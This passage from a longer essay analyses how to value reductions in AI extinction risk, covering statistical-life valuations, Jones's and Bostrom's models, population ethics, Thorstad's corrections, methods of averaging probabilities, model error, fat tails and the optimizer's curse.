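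Officials have some freedom in choosing the price they put on a life. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, then withdrew the policy in a Federal Register notice (2026). The price also rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. Whether to apply the American figure to the whole world or use a lower one for poorer countries is therefore a moral decision.

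A larger problem is that the price comes from small risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) explains that its policies slightly lower the risk of death for many people, rather than guaranteeing that any particular person will survive. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death has a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million, but couldn't pay $14.2 million to escape certain death unless they were rich. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* points out that a person facing certain death might hand over everything they own beyond what they need to subsist. Most people would refuse any sum offered in return for dying. Humanity therefore couldn't pay the $114 quadrillion to survive, and that sum wouldn't compensate anyone for extinction.

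This objection weakens Shulman and Thornley's calculation less. They multiply the price by a small cut in risk, about 1 in 1,800 per person over ten years, which is much closer to the risks in the choices that produced the price. But those choices were about individual deaths. A roofer who accepts higher pay for dangerous work expects family, friends and country to carry on after a fatal fall. If people would pay extra to prevent everyone from dying together, the official price is too low for extinction.

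The value of a statistical life may also be a poor guide to what governments are willing to pay. The forum post *the value of a statistical life is not a good metric* argues that agencies use the figure inconsistently and only in specific circumstances. Chevalier's estimate of $0.75 million per life for asteroid defence is consistent with that objection.

### How much risk is worth taking to get rich?

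AI could also make people far richer, so a planner deciding whether to use it must weigh that gain against the possible loss. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses how long to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that any survivors then consume the same amount forever.

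Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything therefore costs as much as 6% of consumption. Since running the AI for another year adds 10%, it is worth switching on. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then costs as much as the 10% growth brings. In general, the stopping point is where

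value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

How soon this happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption diminishes. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, without limit. If the utility function curves more sharply, each doubling adds less than the one before. The parameter γ measures this curvature and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2 and today's satisfaction is 6, doubling consumption raises satisfaction to 6.5, doubling consumption again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

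| | Logarithmic (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption when the AI stops | 55 times today's | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
| Years of running it | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

A planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, and a planner with a γ of 2 accepts one in 25, although they agree on every fact about the AI. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, neither should switch the AI on, because the first year's loss would equal 12% of consumption and the gain only 10%.

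The logarithmic planner takes such a large gamble partly because the economy in this model can't grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, let the economy grow by 2% a year while the AI is off. In the case where this mattered most, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15.

Jones's second model also includes ordinary growth of 2%, and asks for the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking to have the AI permanently:

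| | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists often use a γ above 1. Economists can estimate γ from people's ordinary choices, but nobody has observed how people value 55 times today's consumption.

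Halving death rates matters so much because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction would be a greater loss. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

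Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and gets a higher figure still. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, the launch raises average life expectancy when

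(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would still be 33%. These limits assume that the choice is between launching now and never launching. When people can wait for safety to improve, Bostrom's model usually recommends a delay of less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

Life expectancy is an average, so by the same arithmetic a treatment certain to kill 96% of humanity would count as worthwhile if it let the other 4% live for 1,400 years. Jones acknowledges a similar limitation in the model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones notes that this could justify accepting less risk. Bostrom presents the calculation as one way of looking at the problem and leaves the interests of future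 generations for later work.

### People who may never exist

Future generations were the whole point of Bostrom's calculation in 2013. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes it and sets out the steps. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and that each lives for 100 years. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100, or 10¹⁶ lives. A cut in the risk of extinction of one millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

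10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

or 100 million. For people alive today, the same cut would save 80 lives on average. Bostrom called the 10¹⁶ conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

To accept this result, you have to believe that adding a happy person to the world is good in the same way as saving one, and that it is just as good a million years from now. You also have to believe that future lives will be worth living on the whole, and that their value adds up without limit. The total view is the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever has it.

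The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would kill only 80 million more people, yet Parfit thought it many times worse because it would also prevent all later generations. Many people agree with him, but they don't need the total view to do so. They may care that science, art and every culture would end, or that nobody would finish what earlier generations began. Those are reasons to think extinction is especially bad, but they don't make it 10¹⁶ times as bad as one death.

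The main opposing view is neutrality, which Jan Narveson defended in 1973. On this view, making people happy is good, but creating more happy people is not good in itself. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't harmed the child, because that child never exists. In the same way, extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but the people who were never born as a result would not be victims.

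Neutrality has trouble with cases that seem just as clear. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly, although that child doesn't exist yet either. If future misery counts against creating someone, it is hard to explain why future happiness doesn't count in favor. Or suppose a couple could have a child with a good life or a different child with an excellent one. If each choice is exactly as good as having no child, the two choices must be equally good, which seems false. A defender can answer that having a child is neither better nor worse than having none, but also not exactly as good. The total view has a notorious problem too, because it ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes.

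One intermediate position counts future people but gives them less weight the later they live. In Bostrom's scenario, about 10 million people are born each year for a billion years. If each year of delay lowers the weight of a life by 1%, they count for about 1 billion lives in total, ten million times fewer than 10¹⁶. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth about 10 future lives.

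Economists have a good reason to discount future money, since a dollar matters less to people who will be richer. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that you can accept this without discounting anyone's welfare. You get the 10 lives only if you think a person's happiness matters less just because it comes later, which many philosophers reject.

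### Thorstad's three corrections

Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and still thinks that calculations like Bostrom's greatly exaggerate the value of reducing the risk. His first correction is to distinguish period risk, the chance of extinction in a single century, from cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point over many centuries. If the risk in every century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ.

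A billion years is 10 million centuries. At a risk of 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long is a decimal point followed by more than 43,000 zeros. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance requires

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

so r must be about 8 × ln(10) ÷ 10,000,000, or 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad's working paper prints 1.6.) Ord's estimate for this century is one in six, about 90,000 times higher. If "existential risk" in Bostrom's calculation means the risk over the whole billion years, then lowering it by a millionth of a percentage point is an enormous achievement, which would require almost perfect safety for millions of centuries. Thorstad doubts that anyone today can do much about the risk in most of those centuries.

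The natural alternative is to ask what it is worth to lower the risk in this century alone. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* answers this with a simple model that comes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century has the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is

W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity reaches the end of this century, it will have gained v and will still have a future worth W ahead of it. Together these come to v/r. Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, so the cut is worth

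fr × v/r = fv

The same proportional cut in this century's risk is worth the same amount whatever the value of r, because r cancels out. If r is 20%, a 10% cut removes 2 percentage points of risk to a future worth five centuries, a gain of a tenth of a century. If r is 1%, the same proportional cut removes only 0.1 percentage points, but the future is worth a hundred centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century.

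A higher p(doom) doesn't always make reducing the risk more valuable, contrary to a common assumption. If you count only people alive today, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth more when the risk is higher, because it prevents more of their deaths. If you also count future people, and think every century will be as dangerous as this one, that cut is worth the same whatever the risk. Removing a fixed number of percentage points is then worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth as much as a whole century of human existence if the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%.

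Counting future people still increases the benefit of reducing risk in this model. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century and the risk is 20%. Cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth 1 billion lives, or 160 million if only today's 8 billion people count. Including future people therefore multiplies the benefit by about six, compared with more than a million in Bostrom's calculation.

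The result assumes that every century has the same value. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the cut is worth fv/r. A 10% cut is then worth half of the present century if the risk is 20%, and 50 times the present century if the risk is 0.2%, so growth makes the future more valuable mainly if the risk is low.

Thorstad's second correction is for background risk, the danger from everything that a measure doesn't address. In a widely cited calculation, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the programme costs about 13 cents for each year of life it saves. But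 people who escape a pandemic may still die in some other catastrophe. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to about $50 per year of life, and to $250 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The same correction applies to AI safety if other dangers would remain once AI was safe.

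The third correction is for population, which Bostrom's calculation holds at a billion people. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries they have too few to replace the population. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. That is about three times the number alive today, and smaller than 10¹⁶ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

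Nobody can predict birth rates thousands of years ahead, and groups that have many children could eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too. He also allows that digital minds might multiply far more readily than people, especially if they were designed to value expansion. Anyone who counts such minds equally with humans would then have to ask whether AI that replaced humanity, and lived well, would be a loss on the scale of 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad notes that this view could favour the safety of digital populations even to the detriment of human ones.

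Settling other planets doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Christian Tarsney modelled people who spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and compared $1 million spent on their survival with $1 million spent on health today. Spending on survival did more good if the risk of extinction was below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad changed one assumption, so that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, that limit fell to about 0.15%.

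### Will the danger pass?

The result that a cut in the risk is worth only fv depends on the risk staying the same forever. Many people who worry about this century think instead that humanity is in a "time of perils". On this hypothesis, people have gained the technology to destroy themselves before learning to control it, but if they survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

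*High risk, low reward* calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value can be very large, but only if the danger passes quickly and the risk afterwards is tiny. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so later safety adds almost nothing to the value.

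Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that it will, because richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the danger comes mainly from new technology, which wealth won't necessarily make safer. For example, technology that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. He leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the danger by putting civilization under a single power that can prevent other catastrophes. This is a serious omission for anyone applying his results to AI, because if a well-controlled AI would make later centuries safe, surviving its arrival could be worth far more than fv.

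In a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that a lasting high risk would reduce the value of protecting future people from "overwhelming" to just "large", and said he had made much the same point in his own book. But he didn't think Bostrom had made a mistake. He argued that a measure that lowers this century's risk doesn't also have to make later centuries safe, because there may already be some chance that they will be. Ord suggested that a one-in-a-million chance would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and he thought the real chance was much higher, pointing out that the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years.

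Suppose the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives and a safety measure affects only this century's risk. If humanity's chance of lasting safety after that is one in a million, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would add 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶, or 100 expected lives, compared with Bostrom's figure of 100 million. If the chance is 10%, the same cut would add 10 million. The nautilus shows that a line of animals can last as long as this future requires, but nautiluses have never faced dangers from their own technology.

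In December 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar reply with more explicit numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first, preventing a catastrophe is a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were guaranteed. Bostrom's 100 million lives would shrink to 1 million, which is still a great many for such a small cut in risk. Bentham's Bulldog applies the same reasoning to population: even if people will probably have few children, a 1% chance that they fill the available space leaves a hundredth of the original value.

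The arithmetic is right, and it exposes a weakness in Thorstad's argument. To bring down the expected value, Thorstad has to show that a vast future is so unlikely that its size no longer makes up for its low probability. But nobody derived the two 10% chances from evidence, and the rest of the reply depends even more on guesses. Bentham's Bulldog prefers to start from 10⁵² future lives, an estimate that includes far more than people on Earth, and argues that the true average is higher still because there is some chance of even larger numbers. Dividing a figure that large by a hundred, or by a million, makes no practical difference.

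Ord thought Thorstad could have made a stronger objection. Ord wrote that the estimates might be roughly right as averages even though most of the value comes from a few extreme and unlikely futures, and that people might then reasonably doubt whether they should compare their options by averages at all.

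## What happens to the product when both factors are uncertain?

Someone unsure of both the chance of an AI catastrophe and its size might average the chances they find plausible, do the same for the losses, and multiply the two averages. The product can be badly wrong even if both averages are right.

Suppose Lena thinks two accounts of advanced AI are equally likely. On the first, future systems will be powerful and hard to control, so there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. On the second, they will be much weaker, and there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 billion. The first account implies 800 million expected deaths and the second implies 1 million, so her expected loss is about 400 million deaths. Multiplying her average chance of catastrophe, 5.05%, by her average death toll, 4.5 billion, gives only about 227 million.

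If p is the chance of catastrophe and L is the loss if it happens, the correct formula is

E[pL] = E[p] × E[L] + Cov(p, L)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if high chances tend to go with large losses, negative if they tend to go with small ones, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. In Lena's case it is about 173 million deaths. The same four numbers give very different answers depending on how they are paired:

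| Pairing | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% with 8 billion, 0.1% with 1 billion | 400 million |
| No connection between chance and loss | 227 million |
| 10% with 1 billion, 0.1% with 8 billion | 54 million |

The problem disappears if the event is extinction and only people alive today count, because the loss is then always 8 billion deaths. It returns if future people also count.

### A riskier world has less to lose

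Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the number of biological catastrophes per century separately from the number of years of life each would destroy. Thorstad objects in a footnote that the two are strongly inversely correlated. If catastrophes are frequent, humanity probably won't last long anyway, so each one destroys fewer years of life.

The simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk shows how much this can matter. In that model, getting through the present century is worth 1/r centuries of human existence, where r is the risk per century. Suppose you think r is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%:

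| | Risk this century | Loss if catastrophe happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 20% | 5 centuries | 1 century |
| Safe world | 0.2% | 500 centuries | 1 century |
| Average | 10.1% | 252.5 centuries | 1 century |

The expected loss is one century in either world, so it is also one century on average. Multiplying the average risk by the average loss gives 25.5 centuries instead, because it pairs the dangerous world's risk with the safe world's long future. The correlation between risk and loss would be much weaker if the danger were confined to this century, since we could then infer little from the present risk about how long humanity would otherwise survive.

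Thorstad also states in the footnote that multiplying separate averages is correct only if the product never varies. This is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for the factors to be independent. A constant product is needed for a different calculation, in which a programme's cost divided by its average benefit is treated as its average cost per unit of benefit. If a $100 programme is equally likely to save one life or nine, the cost per life is either $100 or about $11, which averages $56. But a donor who funds many such programmes saves five lives for every $100, so the donor should use the figure of $20 per life.

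### Averaging 1% and one in a million

Even if the loss is fixed at 8 billion deaths, an uncertain person has to choose how to average the probabilities. Suppose Omar trusts two models of AI risk equally. One gives a 1% chance of extinction and the other gives one in a million. The arithmetic mean, which adds the two numbers and divides by two, is about 0.5%. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

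√(0.01 × 0.000001) = 0.0001, or 0.01%

With the arithmetic mean the expected loss is 40 million deaths, and with the geometric mean it is 800,000, which is fifty times lower.

When one person is uncertain between models, expected-value reasoning requires the arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities. If there were 2 million planets, half matching Omar's first model and half his second, about 10,000 planets in the first half would lose everyone, and about one in the second half would. The total would be 10,001, or 0.5%. Using the geometric mean, he would expect only 200.

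Nearly all of Omar's 0.5% comes from the gloomier model. If the other model gave one in a trillion instead of one in a million, his average would still be 0.5%. If he put only 10% of his trust in the gloomier model, the average would fall to 0.1%. He would learn more by checking how much to trust the gloomier model than by refining the other model's number.

Combining different people's estimates is a separate problem, and forecasters disagree about how to do it. Many prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance something happens divided by the chance it doesn't. (A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3.) This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, and for small probabilities it gives almost the same answer as the geometric mean above.

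The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that taking the geometric mean of odds can produce inconsistent probabilities. Suppose three experts assess a three-horse race, and each gives a different horse a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every horse about a 32.5% chance, so the three chances add up to only about 97%, although one of the horses must win. Anyone who sold equal-payout bets on all three horses at those odds would lose money whichever horse won. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each horse exactly one-third.

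A commenter replied that one can scale the three results up until they add to 100%. The post's author pointed out that a horse's chance of winning would then depend on whether anybody asked the experts about the other horses.

The post also concedes that no kind of mean is always right. Suppose you and two experts all start by giving a claim a 50% chance, and each expert then finds separate evidence that lowers their own probability to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1. Together their evidence favours it by 9 to 1, so you should give the claim a 10% chance, which is lower than either expert's figure. If all of you had started at 10% and the experts had each moved up to 25%, you should go to 50%.

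Defenders of the geometric method cite its accuracy on past forecasts. Another commenter reported that on single yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging the logarithms of the odds consistently beat averaging the probabilities. One likely reason is that forecasters who give extreme answers have often seen more evidence, and the geometric method gives those answers more influence. But Metaculus didn't accept forecasts below 1% at the time, so these results don't show how to combine 1% with one in a million.

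Extreme answers can also come from people who know less. In the post's example, one person gives each possible sequence of 20 coin flips a chance of about one in a million, while another gives a particular sequence 10%. Only the second person claims to know something unusual about the coin. Similarly, a sceptic who puts AI extinction at one in a million may have noticed an obstacle that worried people overlooked, or may have missed the danger that worries them. Their estimates alone don't show which. If even one member of a group answers zero, the group's geometric mean will be zero.

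### "Dissolving" AI risk

The best-known attempt to apply this arithmetic to AI is *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), by the health economist Alex Bates. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. They answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's steps, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The average answers ranged from 57%, for the chance that such a system would gain enough power to disempower humanity, to 97%, for the chance that people would have strong incentives to build and use it. Multiplying the six averages gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

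Bates then drew one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%, which Bates gave as the best estimate of the risk.

Many of the results are low because a low answer in a chain can reduce the product by a larger factor than a high answer can raise it. Six steps of 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% reduces the product to 0.8%, a sixth of what it was. Raising one step to 100% instead increases it only to 7.8%.

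The 1.6% is nevertheless the wrong figure to multiply by a loss. Bates describes the 5,000 results as worlds that we might be living in, and a person who doesn't know which world they live in needs the arithmetic mean, as Omar did. That was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure. Just under half of the worlds have a risk of 3% or more, and they contribute more than four-fifths of that average. (The original 18.7% was higher still because Bates had averaged the answers to each question as odds, which gives extra influence to answers close to 100%.)

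A second objection is that shuffling the answers, by drawing each one separately, assumes that a person who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. Suppose a survey has two respondents, one who gives each of six steps a 20% chance and one who gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average about 27%. If we shuffle their answers, each step averages 55% and the six steps multiply to only 2.8%. Shuffling removes a positive covariance like Lena's.

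The effect was smaller in the real survey. Keeping each respondent's answers together, rather than shuffling them between respondents, raised the arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Shuffling removes a bias if the answers are correlated because of respondents' temperament, but it discards real information if the steps themselves are connected.

Bates considered the 1.6% less important than the spread behind it, and urged funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That advice doesn't depend on which mean is correct. Bates also didn't consider 1.6% negligible, observing that a bone marrow donor would think very hard about a procedure with that chance of death.

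### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Scientists who calculate the probability of a disaster are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to your probability of catastrophe, which makes your total about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure further would hardly change your total.

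Assuming that only one argument in a thousand fails is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

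The same reasoning weakens the limits on the risk from RHIC. Dar and colleagues derived their limit in about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the risk they were calculating. Another argument for RHIC's safety relied on the Earth's survival, and it turned out to have a gap, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction five years after RHIC started running, and their corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

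The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that we have very little idea what this is for a particle collider. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, so you have to fall back on what you would have believed without the proof. Critics worried that the method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it's perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

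They also showed that relying on several arguments can reduce the problem. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine at CERN, would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars. The danger is real only if all three arguments fail, which is much less likely than any one of them failing.

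Model error matters less for most AI estimates because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In an example from Ord and colleagues, allowing for model error raises an estimate only from 10% to 10.001%. But that example assumes a tiny chance of error, and arguments about future AI are surely less reliable than particle physics. If you think an argument for a 10% risk has a 30% chance of being flawed, and you would put the risk at 1% without it, your probability should be 7.3%. The correction is noticeable but much smaller than the disagreements among forecasters.

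The possibility that an argument is flawed matters especially to people who are confident that AI is safe. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that extinction is a one-in-a-million event and is 95% sure that the argument is sound. If the sceptic would put the risk at 1% if the argument is wrong, the correct probability is about 0.05%, which is 500 times the argument's figure. For the same reason, someone with an argument for near-certain doom should lower their figure to allow for a mistake.

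### Losses with no ceiling

Some possible losses have no obvious upper limit, so their average can be infinite. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster a hundred times less likely. The successive sizes contribute 10,000 expected deaths, then 1,000, then 100 and so on, for a total of about 11,111. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only ten times less likely, every size contributes 10,000, and the total keeps growing as we include larger disasters.

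Both examples have a fat tail, which means that the chance of an extreme loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little experience of extremes. Past data can show how the climate responds to ordinary changes but cannot rule out a much stronger response to large ones. He combined 22 studies with an allowance for gases released by thawing ground, and guessed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

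Weitzman combined the fat tail with the standard assumption that a dollar matters more when people are poorer. As consumption approaches zero, the value of one more dollar grows without limit. Weitzman's dismal theorem states that if the chance of near-total ruin doesn't shrink fast enough to compensate, a dollar saved for the future is worth an infinite amount on average. Cost-benefit analysis would then justify giving up almost anything today. To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a large but limited value on the survival of civilization, much as economists put a value on a statistical life. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that value, which nobody has measured.

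William Nordhaus of Yale, another leading climate economist, replied that a fat tail is not sufficient for the theorem. In a draft called *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he worked through a simple case. Let γ measure how sharply the utility function curves, as in Jones's models, and suppose that the probability of consumption close to some very low level c is proportional to cᵏ, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Multiplying this by the utility of c and adding up over all low levels gives a finite answer only if

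γ < k + 2

Expected utility is finite when γ is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but infinitely bad when γ is 3.5 and k is 1. The theorem therefore requires either a very fat tail or very strong aversion to poverty, and a slight change to either assumption can make an infinite answer finite.

Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to treat ruin as infinitely bad, and proposed treating it as extremely bad instead. Suppose we could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy humanity. On Weitzman's assumption about welfare, we should pay even if the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this. Nordhaus also found that past economic disasters did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to hold.

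Nordhaus's most useful point for AI is that an infinite expected loss may not affect what anyone should do. If no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, their contribution to the loss would be the same under every policy, so it would not affect the comparison. He suggested testing whether the tail matters to a decision by repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events included. Officials deciding how far from an earthquake fault to build could plan first for the once-in-a-century earthquake, then for the once-in-a-thousand-years one, and so on. They can stop once the recommended distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the analysis has no best answer.

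In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman defended the more modest claim that unlikely disasters are almost certain to have a large influence on the economics of climate change. Nordhaus accepted that such events are sometimes extremely important, so the two largely agreed on this point.

Expected deaths among people alive today can't be infinite, because AI can kill at most 8 billion of them. The expected loss is also finite in Jones's models, where the loss from extinction is only the finite value of the lives it cuts short. But Nordhaus's test becomes a problem when future lives count without limit. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives and a one in a billion chance that it could hold 10⁵². The first possibility adds 10¹⁵ lives to the average and the second adds 10⁴³, so the less likely one accounts for almost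 all of the average. Anyone who then thinks of a still larger possible future must recalculate the average.

### Why the largest estimate is probably too high

People often calculate expected losses to compare several dangers or projects and choose the one with the biggest number. Choosing this way introduces its own error, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

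Suppose a donor compares ten safety projects, each of which would prevent 100 deaths in expectation. The donor's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 177, so a donor who funds that project will typically overestimate its benefit by about 77 deaths. With a hundred such projects, the highest estimate would average about 225. This happens because the highest estimate is usually one that erred upwards. If some projects are harder to assess than others, the highest estimate is also likely to belong to one of the most poorly understood.

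The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what you would have expected before making it, and to pull harder on less reliable ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for this in 2011, when some donors were comparing well-studied charities with speculative projects whose estimated benefits were vastly larger. If past projects and errors both follow a bell curve, the formula is

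corrected estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

where w is the variance among projects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Suppose projects prevent 10 deaths per $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of 10:

| | Careful study | Rough guess |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths prevented per $1 million | 30 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 5 | 1,000 |
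| Weight, w | 0.8 | 0.0001 |
| Corrected estimate | 26 | 10.1 |

The project with the rough guess looked more than thirty times better than the one with the careful study, but after the correction it is less than half as good. A guess of 1,000 deaths prevented that could easily be wrong by 1,000 gives almost no information about a project that was already very unlikely to prevent more than 40.

The result depends mostly on that last assumption, because on a bell curve a project a hundred times better than average is practically impossible. Suppose instead that projects differ by multiples, so that a typical one prevents 10 deaths, about two-thirds are within a factor of three of that, and the rough guess is usually within a factor of ten of the truth. The same formula, applied to the logarithms, then gives the guess a weight of 0.2 and a corrected median of about 25. The arithmetic mean,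 which is the expected value the donor needs, is higher, at about 43, because the project has some chance of being extraordinarily good. The speculative project now beats the careful study, whose corrected figure is about 29.

GiveWell can use the measured results of many health programmes to decide which of these pictures fits charities better. A donor who wants to prevent extinction has no such results. If the donor picked AI safety work because its estimated benefit was the largest on a long list, they should probably lower that estimate. The donor must judge how far to lower it, and on these numbers that judgment decides which project gets the money.

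## Should a small chance of an enormous loss decide what we do?

Suppose a government trusts its probability of AI catastrophe, has settled what counts as a loss, and has correctly multiplied the probability by the size of the loss. It still needs a reason to act on the product, which is only an average of the possible outcomes. Economists and philosophers give two main reasons for choosing by averages.

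### Averages in the long run

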